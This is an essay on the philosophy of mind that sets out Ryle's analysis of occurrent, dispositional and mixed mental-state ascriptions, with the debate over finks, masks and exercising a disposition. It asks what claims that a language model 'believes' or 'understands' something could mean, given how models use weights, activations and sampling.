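# Occurrent and dispositional ascriptions of mental states, and their application to language models

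## Occurrences, dispositions and the parts of a language model

An occurrent ascription of a mental state describes something happening in a person's mind at a particular time, as in "he has just realised that he left the oven on". A dispositional ascription describes how the person would think, feel or act if the occasion arose, so "she knows French" can be true while she is asleep. Philosophers of mind often use the distinction, but many everyday sentences do not fit clearly into either category.

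A teacher who says "she understands what she is reading" of a pupil with a page about the tides open in front of her seems to be describing the present. The girl is following the argument, not just running her eyes along the lines, and nobody could say it of her while she slept. But the teacher also commits himself to claims about what would happen in other circumstances. If he asked her why there are two high tides a day, she could give him the page's explanation. If a misprint had swapped "moon" and "sun", she would probably have stumbled over it. He is committed to this even though he asks nothing and the page has no misprint. If he did ask and she had nothing to say, he would take his remark back, even as a description of the minute before the question. Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Concept of Mind* (1949), called such statements "mongrel categorical"; a plainer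 name is mixed statements.

People now talk in the same way about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They say that a model understands a contract, knows the capital of Mongolia, believes that the user is a child, or means what it says when it apologises. To work out what these remarks claim, we need to know what the two sides of the teacher's remark are and what in a model either side could describe.

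An occurrent state is a mental state or event that is happening at a particular time, such as judging now that it is raining. A disposition is a property that consists in, or supports, what a thing would do if certain conditions held. Sugar is soluble even in the packet, for example, since it would dissolve if put in tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example "Corina runs a six-minute mile." This can be true while she is in bed, but only if there are some conditions under which she would run one.

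When sugar dissolves, the dissolving manifests its solubility because it comes about through the exercise of that disposition. An event that merely coincides with a disposition does not manifest it. If a man who believes that it will rain is carrying an umbrella only because he has just bought it, his carrying it does not manifest the belief, though it looks exactly as if it did.

An occurrent mental state may not have to be conscious. Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, a thesis on the metaphysics of belief, gives the example of Katy, who knocks a glass that she believes to be precious out of a cupboard and catches it without thinking. Her belief influences the catch, but she need not have had any conscious thought. Bartlett (2018), in *Occurrent states*, proposes that occurrent states are active states. He rejects both the equation of "occurrent" with "conscious" and the suggestion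 that an occurrent state is simply the manifestation of a disposition. Steward (2018), in *Occurrent States*, argues that it is hard to explain how anything occurrent could be a state at all, which is one reason to let the term cover events too. If "occurrent" requires only that something is happening at a time, one can ask what is occurrent in a language model without first settling whether the model is conscious.

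### What a thing would do

A counterfactual conditional is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if I had dropped this glass, it would have smashed". It can be true of a glass that nobody ever drops. A disposition can also exist without ever being manifested, so it is natural to suppose that the glass's fragility just is the truth of some such conditional.

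That simple analysis fails, as Paterson and many others hold. The best-known counterexample comes from C. B. Martin's paper "Dispositions and Conditionals" (1994). Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the conditional is true even while the wire is dead. An object can also have a disposition when the conditional is false. A fragile glass packed in enough foam would survive a fall, though it is no less fragile than before.

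So a conditional can be good evidence of a disposition without being the same thing. Some feature of the object's make-up usually explains why the conditional holds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of a new rubber band, which stretches and springs back because of the material it is made of. Philosophers call such a feature the disposition's categorical basis, and they disagree about whether the disposition is identical with its basis or merely depends on it.

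### Two uses of "dispositional"

Harry, another character from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that plaid ties are hideous. When a colleague walks in wearing one and the thought comes to him, he has the belief occurrently. The rest of the time it is a standing belief, one he has without thinking of it. In his Gifford Lectures, H. H. Price gave the example of his own belief that Rome was founded in 753 BC. He had held it for many years on the authority of his teachers, but he had certainly not been assenting to the proposition all that time.

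Many authors call a standing belief a "dispositional belief", meaning only that the person is not currently using it. The term does not commit them to any theory of what a belief is. On one common picture, a standing belief is a representation stored in memory, and it becomes occurrent when the person retrieves it for reasoning or planning. A representationalist, who thinks that believing is a matter of having an inner representation that plays a certain causal role, can accept all of this.

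Dispositionalism is the contested theory that believing something is just having a suitable set of dispositions. This applies to Harry at all times, including when the colleague walks in. On this view, his thought about the tie is a manifestation of his belief. A strict dispositionalist may have to deny that the thought is itself a belief, since a passing thought does not seem to be the kind of thing that could be a structure of dispositions.

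"Harry's belief about ties is dispositional" may mean that he is not currently thinking about ties, which is uncontroversial when he is thinking about something else. Or it may mean that his belief is nothing more than what he is apt to do, say and perhaps feel. Most philosophers of mind would reject this second claim, since they lean towards some form of representationalism. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. If researchers found a representation of Rome's founding date stored in a model, they would have found something like a stored belief in the representationalist's sense. They would not yet have shown that the model has the dispositions a dispositionalist requires, because the model may never use that representation.

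Storing information is weak grounds for ascribing a belief. Palermos observes that we do not take ourselves to know all the phone numbers stored in our SIM cards, and he questions whether we have any beliefs that are not presently occurrent. Perhaps, on his view, you did not know what you had for breakfast until the question came up. That is hard to accept, and most philosophers still posit standing beliefs without much worry. But they need to explain what memory has that the SIM card lacks.

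### Believing and being disposed to believe

Does 3,000 plus 41 make 3,041? Most people can answer at once, and most have never considered that sum. Did they believe it yesterday?

The epistemologist Robert Audi would say that they did not believe it yesterday. They had a disposition to believe it, which is a disposition to form a belief that one does not yet have. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Audi's collected papers, *Rational Belief*, quotes how he distinguishes the two. We reach what we already believe by "a retrieval process that draws on memory", but we reach what we are merely disposed to believe only by forming the belief. We retrieve the belief that 7 plus 5 makes 12, whereas we have to work out the larger sum, however quickly we do it.

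If people can believe things they have never thought of, they have a great many beliefs. Paterson discusses an example from William Lycan, who supposes that his wife Mary believes that she is less than eighteen feet tall. If she believes this without ever having thought of it, then by the same reasoning she believes that she is less than nineteen feet tall, less than twenty, and so on without end. Following Audi, Paterson prefers to say that she believes none of these things until she thinks of them.

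Paterson argues that even if beliefs are dispositions, and Mary would say yes if anyone asked her, she has only a disposition to acquire the relevant disposition. Spectacles that darken in sunlight do not have the properties of dark glasses indoors; sunlight gives them those properties, much as a question gives Mary the disposition. Similarly, in Martin's example, touching a wire to test whether it is live makes it live. The fact that Mary would say yes if we asked therefore does not show that she believed it before we asked.

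Other philosophers describe Mary differently. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States, which one may be said to have believed "tacitly" before reading it. Some writers also call these tacit beliefs "dispositional", which gives that word a third use.

Audi's view is hard to maintain because he has to distinguish a disposition to believe something from the mere capacity to come to believe it. Anyone with pencil and paper, for example, has the capacity to come to believe what the product of two large numbers is. Audi answers that when someone has a disposition to believe a proposition, the causal basis of the belief is already present, so they need only think of the proposition to believe it. The reviewer finds this answer valuable but thinks it needs more work. How quickly someone forms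 the belief will not settle whether they had a disposition or only a capacity, since speed comes in degrees.

### One track or many

Ryle called a disposition single-track if it shows itself in only one way, as solubility does when something dissolves. He thought that belief was many-track, meaning that it shows itself in varied ways. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) takes up Ryle's example of a man who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The man says so to himself and others without hesitation, agrees when other people say it, and treads carefully. These behaviours have little in common, and we group them together only because of their bearing on the ice.

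The contrast is less sharp than it looks. David Armstrong held that brittleness can manifest in only one sort of way, by breaking. Paterson objects that a brittle glass may crack, shatter or splinter. The objection is fair, but these are all ways of breaking, and no description as short as "breaking" covers both warning a friend and shifting one's weight to the back foot.

A many-track disposition is hard to test. A man who says that the ice is thin and then walks out onto it has some of the dispositions the belief involves and seems to lack others. But if he wants to fall in, he may lack none of them, because what a belief leads to depends on what else the person believes and wants. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) counts dispositions to think and feel, as well as to behave, among those that matter. It also accepts that there are in-between cases, in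 which it is not quite right to say either that someone has the belief or that she lacks it. On any view of this kind, a single answer to a single question is weak evidence of belief.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible continuation is. The context is all the text available to the model at a given point: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, and what the model has produced so far in the conversation.

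The weights are numbers, many billions of them in a large model. Training gradually adjusts them so that the model assigns higher probability to the tokens that come next in the training text. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, and they determine how it responds to any context. The activations are the numbers that the model computes from the weights and the context while it processes that context. Changing one word of the context changes many of the activations without changing the weights.

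The end of the computation is a probability distribution over the next token:

P(next token | context, weights)

Given a context, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. For example, if the context is "The capital of New Jersey is", "Trenton" might receive 0.97 and "Newark" 0.01, with the remainder spread over all the other tokens. (These figures are invented, and the example treats each name as a single token.) The program then picks one token at random, in proportion to these probabilities or an adjusted version of them, adds it to the context, and runs the computation again for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens already in the context.

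Because the program samples its output, on these figures it will print "Newark" about once in a hundred runs. The weights in those runs are the same as in the runs that print "Trenton", and so are the activations up to the point of sampling. Someone who says that the model believed one thing in one run and something else in another therefore cannot base this on a difference in what the model computed before the word was printed.

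Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material or on scored answers. Developers use it, for example, to turn a general predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions. Fine-tuning changes the weights, whereas telling the model something in conversation changes only the context. If a user mentions that Harry hates plaid ties, the activations for the rest of that conversation may reflect it, but a new conversation starts without the information unless something puts it back into the context. An instance is a model together with one particular context, such as a single conversation. Thousands of instances can run on the same weights at once.

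Suppose a user mentions a week of thaw and asks about walking across a lake, and the model replies that the ice is too thin. Someone remarks that the model believes the ice is thin. She may be claiming any of several things. She may mean that activations computed a moment ago represent the ice as thin. She may mean something about the weights, but she can hardly mean only that, since another instance with the same weights may give the opposite advice to a user who has described a month of hard frost. She may mean that this instance would also object to a plan to drive a van across the lake, and would explain why if asked. Or she may mean, as the teacher did, that something is happening now and is connected with what would happen on request. The same choice arises for "knows", "understands" and "means".

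According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, much of the older literature on belief counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on a sufficiently dispositionalist view of belief, whereas language models might qualify under a wider range of theories if their representations turn out to be complex enough. But to test any of these theories on a model, someone has to ask it questions, and each question becomes part of its context. The answer therefore comes partly from activations that did not exist before the question arrived. A good answer may draw on what the model had already computed from the text, or the question itself may have brought it about, as with Mary's answer about her height.

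## Ryle's statements that report an event and predict others

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) tried to explain how a remark about the present, such as the teacher's about the girl reading about the tides, can depend on what would happen if someone asked. He was arguing against the view, which he traced to Descartes, that anyone who says the girl is attending is reporting an event in a private place that only she can inspect. Ryle called this view the myth of the ghost in the machine. His alternative, in the fifth chapter, "Dispositions and Occurrences", starts with words that do not report events.

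A cigarette-smoker need not be smoking now, but one kind of episode makes him a smoker, and we use the same verb for it. Many dispositional words have no such episode. A baker may be baking, but nobody says that a grocer is "grocing"; he is weighing tea or wrapping up butter. Similarly, a solicitor drafts wills and defends clients, and does not perform a further activity of "solicitoring". Ryle thinks that philosophers who look for a special act of knowing or a special state of believing are like someone who has never seen a solicitor "solicitoring" and concludes that he must do it behind locked doors.

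The grammar of these verbs supports the same conclusion. Nobody says that he knew the date of a battle for two minutes, rested and then started knowing it again. Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, puts this test in linguists' terms. "Jane is swimming" has the continuous form, which marks an activity in progress, while "Jane swims" has the habitual form, which marks something she does from time to time. The verbs that Ryle counts as dispositional take only the habitual form. Place thinks that Ryle probably got the idea of treating mental words as dispositional from Wittgenstein, but that Ryle himself added the claim that a dispositional statement has the force of an "if... then" sentence.

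### Inference tickets

To explain what such a statement is for, Ryle first looks at laws of nature. Someone who knows the law relating a pendulum's length to the speed of its swing can measure two pendulums she has never seen before and work out how much slower the longer one will swing. Ryle wrongly makes the difference proportional to the extra length, but his argument doesn't depend on this. The law doesn't mention either pendulum. Ryle calls it an open hypothetical statement, meaning an "if... then" statement with a word such as "any" or "whenever" in the if-clause. He compares it to a season ticket because its holder can use it to move from one fact to another as often as she likes. A student who could recite the law but never used it to infer anything would not have learned it.

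"This lump of sugar is soluble" is about one particular lump, so it is not a law. But like a law, it is open, because it covers any water, anywhere, at any time. Anyone who accepts it has what Ryle calls an "inference ticket" for that lump. She may predict that it will dissolve if it falls into her tea, explain afterwards where it went, or keep it dry so that it stays in one piece.

The lump's dissolving would satisfy the statement that it is soluble, but the statement doesn't report any incident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* gives the example of Jones, who believes that the earth is round. An endless list of things that he says, does, infers and imagines will satisfy the statement that he believes this. Partly for this reason, the entry denies that Ryle was the kind of behaviourist who hopes to translate every mental term into a set of conditionals about behaviour.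 On its account, he was describing how we use and defend these terms, and he counted silent imagining among the things that support their use.

Inference tickets can also expire, and Ryle says that some are short-term and others long-term. A rubber band may have begun to lose its elasticity last summer, and a person could be ready to do something for only the next ten minutes. So a dispositional statement need not describe a lasting trait.

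Ryle treats "know" and "believe" as dispositional words of different types. He calls "know" a capacity verb, because someone who knows something is equipped to get it right. "Believe" is a tendency verb and implies nothing about getting anything right. Beliefs, like loyalties, may be obstinate, fanatical or childlike, but these words don't apply to knowledge. We ask how someone knows a thing but why he believes it. A man who merely believes that the ice is thin skates as warily as one who knows it, and may claim to know it himself. The difference may be apparent only when someone asks him how he found out.

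### Does an inference need rails?

Ryle thinks a statement can be true without reporting that something exists or is happening. Many true statements, including laws, instead entitle us to infer one thing from another. He therefore rejects a sceptic's demand that, if the sugar in the packet is soluble now, something about the sugar now must make that true. He agrees that a bare potentiality would be a strange thing to find in the world, as though the sugar had an attribute in cold storage.

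Ryle attacks the assumption through a metaphor, the "rails of inference". He argues that when bacteriologists learn to infer from a disease to a bacterium, they do not also discover an invisible bond between the two, on which the inference runs as a train runs on rails. People can find railway lines in the same way they find trains, but they can find such a bond only by noticing that the inference works.

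Ryle then applies this to a wire that conducts electricity. Many people know that the wire conducts without having discovered any hidden process in it. He argues that discovering one would only entitle them to predictions they were already making and were already entitled to make. Those who believe in the hidden process have to infer it from the success of the ordinary predictions. If every inference needs rails, so does this one, and so does the inference to those rails. The regress has no end, so he concludes that the first step was a mistake.

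The regress is a good reply to anyone who thinks we may not call the wire a conductor until we have described what underlies its conductivity. It is a much weaker reply to the modest view that something in the wire explains why the predictions come true. Ryle's remark about usefulness is also wrong as it stands. Someone who understands how electrons move through copper can predict how the wire's resistance will change as it heats up, which she could not have worked out from seeing a bulb light up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the argument against present-day philosophers who hold that every disposition must have a causal basis, but the argument seems to me too weak to settle that question.

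Ryle's argument does establish that we can know that a wire conducts, or that a child knows her tables, without knowing anything about what makes this so. He needs only this for the rest of the chapter.

### Driving with care

Ryle uses the term "heed concepts" for noticing, attending, concentrating, taking care, trying, and thinking what one is doing. He has trouble with them because, unlike knowing, they seem to describe what a person is doing now, yet it is hard to say what that activity is.

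A man who hums as he walks is doing two things, and he can stop either and carry on with the other. A driver who is taking care is not doing two things in that sense, because he cannot stop driving and go on taking care. It is better to use an adverb and say that he is driving carefully, which describes one activity with a special character. But "carefully" is an unusual adverb, because a film of the driver may not show whether it applies, whereas a film of a horse will show whether it is running smoothly or jerkily. The driver may be frowning at the road out of habit, or pretending to take care for his passenger's benefit.

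A pianist who plays "Home, Sweet Home" may be showing a pupil how it should go, making fun of another pianist, practising, or playing by rote without paying attention. According to Ryle, film and gramophone recordings of these performances could be arbitrarily similar.

If the difference lay in a second, hidden activity that accompanies the playing, it would be hard to explain why that activity never goes on by itself, as humming can go on without walking. Nor does it help to think of the activity as inner watching, since a bird-watcher can watch a lawn carefully without also watching himself. People can watch carelessly or carefully, so if doing something carefully required watching oneself do it, one would have to do that watching carefully too, and so watch oneself watching, and so on.

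The other obvious option is that the difference is purely dispositional. This fits how we find out whether a man noticed what he was reading, which is to question him soon afterwards. If he cannot give the gist of the chapter, sees nothing wrong with a passage that contradicts it, and is surprised to hear something it contained, we conclude that he did not notice what he read, unless he has been concussed in the meantime or is half asleep. His own impression does not settle the matter. Ryle describes a child who stares at a poem, mutters the words and plugs his ears, but then can neither recite it nor say what it was about. The teacher will not accept that the child was attending, and the child may stop claiming that he was.

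Being ready for certain tests is only part of attending. One can order a driver to take care, but it makes no sense to order him to be likely to avoid accidents. People also start and stop concentrating, and they find it more tiring to read attentively than to let their eyes drift down the page. If "he is taking care" meant only that he would cope with certain emergencies, we could not explain how he could have begun taking care at the last junction. Ryle concludes that heed words are both dispositional and episodic, since we use them to describe what a person is ready to do and also to report something we could time with a clock.

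Ryle warns against treating this readiness as only a readiness to answer questions, even though we test readers by questioning them. A careful driver can usually say afterwards what he did at a roundabout, but he is also less likely to have had a collision there.

### The missed train, the sugar and the bird

Logicians of Ryle's time commonly divided statements into categorical ones, which state that something is so, and hypothetical ones, which state that one thing is so if another is. Heed statements fit neither class. Ryle argues that the division is too crude, and that a single statement can report what happened, explain it and state what would happen under other conditions.

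Ryle's first example is the reproach "You would miss the last train." The speaker is complaining that the culprit missed the train and that this was just like him. He would also have lacked the right change if he had gone into a telephone box, and missed the last collection if he had had a letter to post, though perhaps he did neither that night. The accusation therefore includes an open hypothetical statement, which one event has satisfied and which also covers other events that may never happen. This makes it a mongrel categorical, or "semi-hypothetical", statement. Ryle claims that most of the examples people give of plain categorical statements are really of this kind.

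Statements of this kind can also describe things other than people. Saying that a lump of sugar is dissolving reports an event, which calling it soluble does not do. But "dissolving" also implies more than "moist", because a lump that is dissolving is soluble and would have dissolved in another cup too.

The clearest of Ryle's cases compares "it is flying south" with "it is migrating", said of the same bird. Migrating is not a separate process that goes on beside the flying, and a complete film of the bird would show only a bird flying south. But "it is migrating" gives us more information, which Ryle describes as telling "not more stories, but a more pregnant story". We may infer from it that the bird is a migrant, and a biologist could then tell us when such birds leave and where they go. The statement also carries a greater risk of being wrong. If the bird is merely escaping from a hawk,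 "it is migrating" is false, though "it is flying south" is still true.

It also makes sense of an everyday explanation. If a child asks why the bird is flying south, "because it is migrating" is a good answer. It explains the flight by telling the child what sort of flight it is, not by naming a separate event that causes it. "Because it is a migrant" means something different, since that would be just as true while the bird sat on its nest.

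Ryle denies that a statement such as "the bird is migrating" is a conjunction of smaller statements. The conjunction "it is flying south, and it is a migrant" leaves out that the flight manifests the bird's habit of migrating. For example, a swallow that has just arrived in England in April might dart south across a field to get away from a cat. It would be a migrant and it would be flying south, but its flight would not be part of a migration.

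Ryle's own argument for the point is less convincing. He compares mixed statements with statements of the form "this is so because that is so", which require both the facts and a licence to infer one from the other. He says that nobody could object that one part of such a statement was true and the other false. But people often make that objection. If I say that the road is wet because it has been raining, you may agree that the road is wet but think that a burst pipe caused it.

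Similarly, someone may agree that the bird is flying south but deny that it is migrating. Yet the statement that it is migrating reports no current event other than the flying. Ryle's critics have pressed him on whether this makes the mixed statement more than the sum of its parts.

Ryle applies the same pattern to the driver. To say that the driver is taking care is to say that he was ready for what did happen, when the lorry in front of him braked, and that he is ready for various things that may never happen, such as a child running into the road. Because both fall under a single readiness, the remark can explain how he dealt with the lorry and predict how he would deal with the child. According to Dougherty's annotated bibliography, *Gilbert Ryle*, some scholars conclude from passages like this that Ryle was an "adverbialist", who thought that mental words describe how people do things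 and do not name anything further.

### What the soldier has learned

To pay heed is always to do something with heed, and Ryle shows that what one is doing affects which tests are fair. A pupil, a proof-reader and an optician's patient may all be told to read the same paragraph carefully. The pupil has to follow the argument, the proof-reader has to spot the misprints, and the patient only has to notice whether the letters look blurred. Succeeding at another reader's task would not count as obeying the order. So when a teacher says that a girl is reading attentively, we need to know what she is reading for before we can say which questions she should be able to answer.

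A sergeant gives the order to fix bayonets, and a soldier fixes his. The soldier is obeying because he would have done something else if the order had been different, and because he would mention the order at once if someone asked what he was doing. If he had not heard the sergeant and had fixed his bayonet for fun at the right moment, he would not have been obeying. His movements don't make the action obedience, since he would make the same ones if he were about to defend himself. Silently telling himself to obey doesn't make it obedience either, because nobody ordered him to do that, and following his own instruction would be another case of obeying.

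Ryle says that the soldier fixes his bayonet "in inverted commas". The soldier is prepared to do whatever he is ordered to do, and he fixes his bayonet only because that is what the sergeant happened to order. Similarly, a mimic shrugs because his victim shrugs, and would have scratched his ear if his victim had done that instead.

"The soldier is obediently fixing his bayonet" and "the bird is migrating" are both mixed statements. But the soldier is applying his mind to what he does and, on Ryle's view, the bird is not, so Ryle needs a further condition to separate them. He suggests that "at least a minimal part of the answer" is that the soldier has learned something and has not forgotten it. Sugar does not learn to dissolve, and Ryle assumes that birds do not learn to fly south in the autumn. A new recruit, by contrast, may hear the order and not know what to do with his bayonet.

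Learning, in Ryle's sense, prepares a person for "variable calls within certain ranges", so merely acquiring a habit is not enough. Someone may get into the habit of sleeping on his right side, or of saying "Tweedledee" whenever he hears "Tweedledum", but this shows nothing about his intellect or character. A child who can only recite the multiplication tables from beginning to end has barely begun to learn them. She must also be able to answer sums picked at random and work out how many toes there are in a room with six people. A climber is not yet trained if he can manage only the easy practice routes on which his instructor taught him, in the same weather and with the same movements.

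The range of calls matters more here than the history of instruction. If a bird learned its route by following older birds, we would not conclude from this alone that it was applying its mind. We would also want to know what it did when it found that a marsh where it usually fed had dried up. Ryle does not discuss such a case. He offers his condition only as a minimal part of the answer, so he does not claim that everything that meets it has a mind.

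Given this condition, Ryle can say that a person does something with heed when he has had some training, is meeting an actual call, and is meeting it in such a way that he would also have met some of the other calls in that range. The definition requires only some, because a careful driver may still fail to avoid a donkey that bolts out of a side street, and one such failure does not show that he was not taking care. Ryle does not say how many failures would show it, and he could hardly do so, since he thinks people can take great, reasonable or only slight care.

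The donkey example also shows that a person can be ready for something without having thought of it, since the driver may never have considered that a donkey might appear. He might also have expected a donkey and still not be ready for one, perhaps because he was going too fast to stop. Readiness is therefore not a matter of having gone through a list of possible emergencies in advance, though drivers sometimes prepare that way.

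### Saying what one is doing

Someone who has been attending to a task can usually say at once what he has been doing. This may seem surprising if attending does not involve watching oneself, but Ryle explains it by how we learn. Adults instruct and correct a child while she is trying to do something, and she gradually learns to give herself the same instructions and corrections. Ryle compares her to a football referee. A referee who is ready to give a ruling when the game needs one is also ready to tell a journalist what has just happened. He only has to put what he already knows into other words, without first investigating his own rulings.

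The comparison also explains why people who invent jokes or write lyrics often cannot say much about how they do it. Ryle points out that we cannot talk ourselves through these activities. If he is right, a person's inability to describe what she is doing is only weak evidence that she is doing it without heed, at least for skills that nobody can teach by talking.

### Why belief is not on the list

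Ryle treats "believe" and "know" as dispositional words and does not give them this mixed analysis. In his account, the incidents that satisfy them are things the person says, does, imagines or feels. A skater who tells herself that the ice is thin is manifesting her belief, as Harry did when he thought about the tie, so there is little room for a second, occurrent way of believing it. Dougherty notes that the philosopher William Alston challenged the underlying assumption that nothing can be both a disposition and an occurrence.

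The two kinds of word can still apply to the same skater at the same moment. "She is skating warily" is a mixed statement, because it reports that she is moving over the ice now and that she is ready to turn back if it creaks. For Ryle, "She believes the ice is thin" reports no event, but it explains why we should expect her to skate warily.

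## Whether a mixed statement is more than the sum of its parts

Ryle denied that a mixed statement is a "conjunctive assemblage of detachable sub-statements", but he was less clear about what it is. If a bird can fly south and be ready to do whatever migrating birds do without actually migrating, then "it is migrating" must also mean that the flight and the readiness are connected. Philosophers disagree about what the connection is and whether it requires a particular state inside the bird.

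The following notation is not Ryle's. Let E be the event that the statement reports, such as the bird's flying south at noon today. Let K be the range of circumstances that the statement covers. For each circumstance c in K, let r(c) be what the bird would do if c held. For example, if a crosswind pushed the bird west, it would turn back towards the south. Place thinks that "migrating" mostly adds information about the coming weeks, in which the bird is disposed to keep flying until it reaches a different climate.

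There are then at least three ways to analyse the statement:

- Conjunction: E occurs, and for every c in K, if c held, the bird would do r(c).
- Manifestation: E occurs through the exercise of a disposition, and the same disposition supports the claims about what the bird would do if c held.
- Inner state: a present state of the bird causes E, and facts about what the bird would do in other circumstances are only evidence that it is in that state.

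On the conjunction analysis, the flight need not be related to the bird's readiness for crosswinds. On the manifestation analysis, the same disposition has to account for both. On the inner-state analysis, the statement is about the flight and its cause, so it could in principle be true even if all the conditionals were false.

### A migrant chased by a hawk

A defender of the conjunction analysis can answer the problem of the swallow that flees south from a cat in April. In April the swallow is a migrant only in the sense that it will be disposed to leave in the autumn. It is not yet disposed to fly to Africa, so most of the conditionals are false of it.

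Suppose instead that it is late September and the swallow is ready to migrate. It has put on fat, and if nothing disturbed it, it would set off within the hour, correct its course in a crosswind, and stop to feed on the way. Then a hawk dives at it from the north, and it flies south only to escape. The swallow is flying south and is still ready to migrate, but it is not migrating. If the hawk gave up, the swallow might well return to its perch. Both conjuncts are true, but the statement that the swallow is migrating is false, so the conjunction analysis fails.

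Ryle's soldier who fixes his bayonet for fun at the right moment is the same kind of case, since he may also be perfectly ready to obey any order he hears.

Ryle's account of motives runs into the same difficulty. He imagines a man who gives up a well-paid post for a humble government job, and asks whether he did it from patriotism or to avoid military service. If the man's own account is not reliable, Ryle would have us find out what sort of man he is, for example whether he is timid and hates regimentation, or cares little about money and would sacrifice anything to help win the war. But he may be both timid and patriotic and still have taken the job purely out of fear, so knowing his character would not tell us why he took it. Ryle says that doing something from a motive is doing just the sort of thing that the motive is an inclination to do, but either motive would incline the man to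 take this job.

Donald Davidson made the general point in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. He concluded that when someone does act for a reason, the reason must be among the causes of the action.

A defender of the conjunction analysis could still add conditionals to K about the flight the swallow is making now, since those so far have mostly been about what it would do on its journey. For example, if a crosswind pushed it west, a migrating swallow would turn back towards the south, while a swallow fleeing a hawk would probably carry on west. Such conditionals are good evidence of whether a bird is migrating, but they save the analysis only if they are true of every migrating bird and false of every bird that is merely fleeing.

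### Finks and masks

The standard reason for doubting that conditionals can capture dispositions is Martin's example of a dead wire that a device makes live whenever a conductor touches it. Martin called the device an "electro-fink", and philosophers now use "fink" for anything that gives an object a disposition, or takes it away, in the circumstances that would test for it. The device can also work in reverse, cutting off the supply to a live wire the moment a conductor touches it. The wire is live before then, even though no current would flow if a conductor touched it.

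A fink can also mislead us about the fleeing swallow. Suppose the hawk is tiring, and any gust strong enough to push the swallow off course would make the hawk give up. The swallow, already in the air, would then start its journey to Africa at once and turn south. So it is true, even while the swallow is fleeing, that it would turn back south if a crosswind pushed it west. But this is true only because the gust would start the migration, much as touching Martin's wire makes it live. Adding the conditional about crosswinds to K therefore does not rule out this swallow.

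A mask stops a disposition from manifesting without removing it, as the foam does for the fragile glass. Similarly, a swallow may be migrating even though there is a net just west of its path. If a crosswind pushed it west, it would hit the net and would not return to its course.

Place asks how the electro-fink could detect that a conductor was touching the wire unless some current was already flowing. He also offers a repair that doesn't depend on this objection. An event always has several causes, and a conditional such as "if a conductor touched the wire, current would flow" mentions only one of them. We should therefore read the conditional as holding other things being equal, which requires that no device interferes between the disposition and its manifestation. Place thinks Ryle could have given this answer with a better theory of causation.

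It is hard to say what "other things being equal" covers. If it means only "unless something prevents it", then almost anything, including a cannonball, would break if dropped, other things being equal. People have a rough idea of what counts as a fair test, and they know that dropping a glass in its packing is not a fair test of whether it is fragile. This rough idea is good enough for glasses and birds, but it does not give us a definition of a disposition that someone could apply without already knowing what the disposition is.

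David Lewis proposed a more exact repair in "Finkish Dispositions" (1997). Roughly, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus if it has some intrinsic property that would join with the stimulus to cause the response, if the thing received the stimulus and kept that property for long enough. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has because of what it is like in itself, whatever its surroundings. This definition correctly counts Martin's live wire as live, because current would flow if the wire kept its present electrical state when touched. It also correctly counts the dead wire as dead, since that wire has no such state to keep.

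Lewis's amendment is less helpful with masks. The packed glass keeps its molecular structure throughout the fall and still does not break. The philosopher Alexander Bird raised this objection in "Dispositions and Antidotes" (1998), with the example of a poison that does no harm because the person who swallows it also takes an antidote. A defender of the amendment can answer that the relevant stimulus is being dropped without packing, or swallowing the poison without an antidote, but must then exclude every other possible mask too.

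Even a perfect definition of the disposition to migrate would not fix the conjunction analysis. The swallow in September has that disposition, and Lewis's account can explain what having it amounts to, but we also need to know whether the swallow is exercising it in its current flight.

### Exercising a disposition

The manifestation analysis gives the right answer about the hawk because the swallow's flight is not an exercise of its disposition to migrate. But "exercise" has to mean something stronger than "effect". Suppose the swallow's readiness to migrate makes it restless, and its fluttering on the wire attracts the hawk. If the swallow had not been ready to migrate, the hawk would not have noticed it, and it would not be flying south. The disposition is then one of the causes of the flight, but the flight is still not an exercise of it, because the swallow is only fleeing.

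Philosophers call this sort of case deviant causation. The best-known example comes from Davidson's "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He realises that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause him to let go unintentionally, though they could have led him to do it on purpose. Davidson doubted that anyone could state in general how a desire and belief must cause an action for it to be intentional.

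In his discussion of agitation, Ryle draws a related distinction between symptoms and exercises. He counts a woman's wringing her hands in anguish as a symptom, and making a joke as an exercise of a sense of humour. Writers on the metaphysics of powers likewise distinguish the exercise of a power from its further effects. If migrating geese stop in a field and eat the wheat, the farmer's financial loss is an effect of the migration but not part of migrating.

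The restless swallow plausibly differs from one that is really migrating because only the migrating swallow's disposition continues to guide its flight. Whatever makes the migrating swallow ready to deal with crosswinds also keeps it on its present course. In the restless swallow, the disposition helps to start the flight, and after that the bird steers by where the hawk is. But guidance cannot fully explain what it is to exercise a disposition, because a glass exercises its fragility when it breaks, and nothing guides the breaking.

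Without a general definition of "exercise", a supporter of the manifestation analysis may have to treat it as a basic notion that we understand through clear examples. I think this weakens the analysis but doesn't refute it. We can be confident that the climber did not let go on purpose even if we can't define acting on purpose.

The supporter also has to say which events count as exercises of which dispositions. Longworth (2025), in *Gilbert Ryle as a Fidgetty Cook Wilsonian*, raises this question about factual knowledge, asking what knowledge is most fundamentally a capacity to do if it is a capacity. It is easy to say what a migratory bird does when it exercises its disposition to migrate, but much harder to say what someone does when they exercise their knowledge that Rome was founded in 753 BC.

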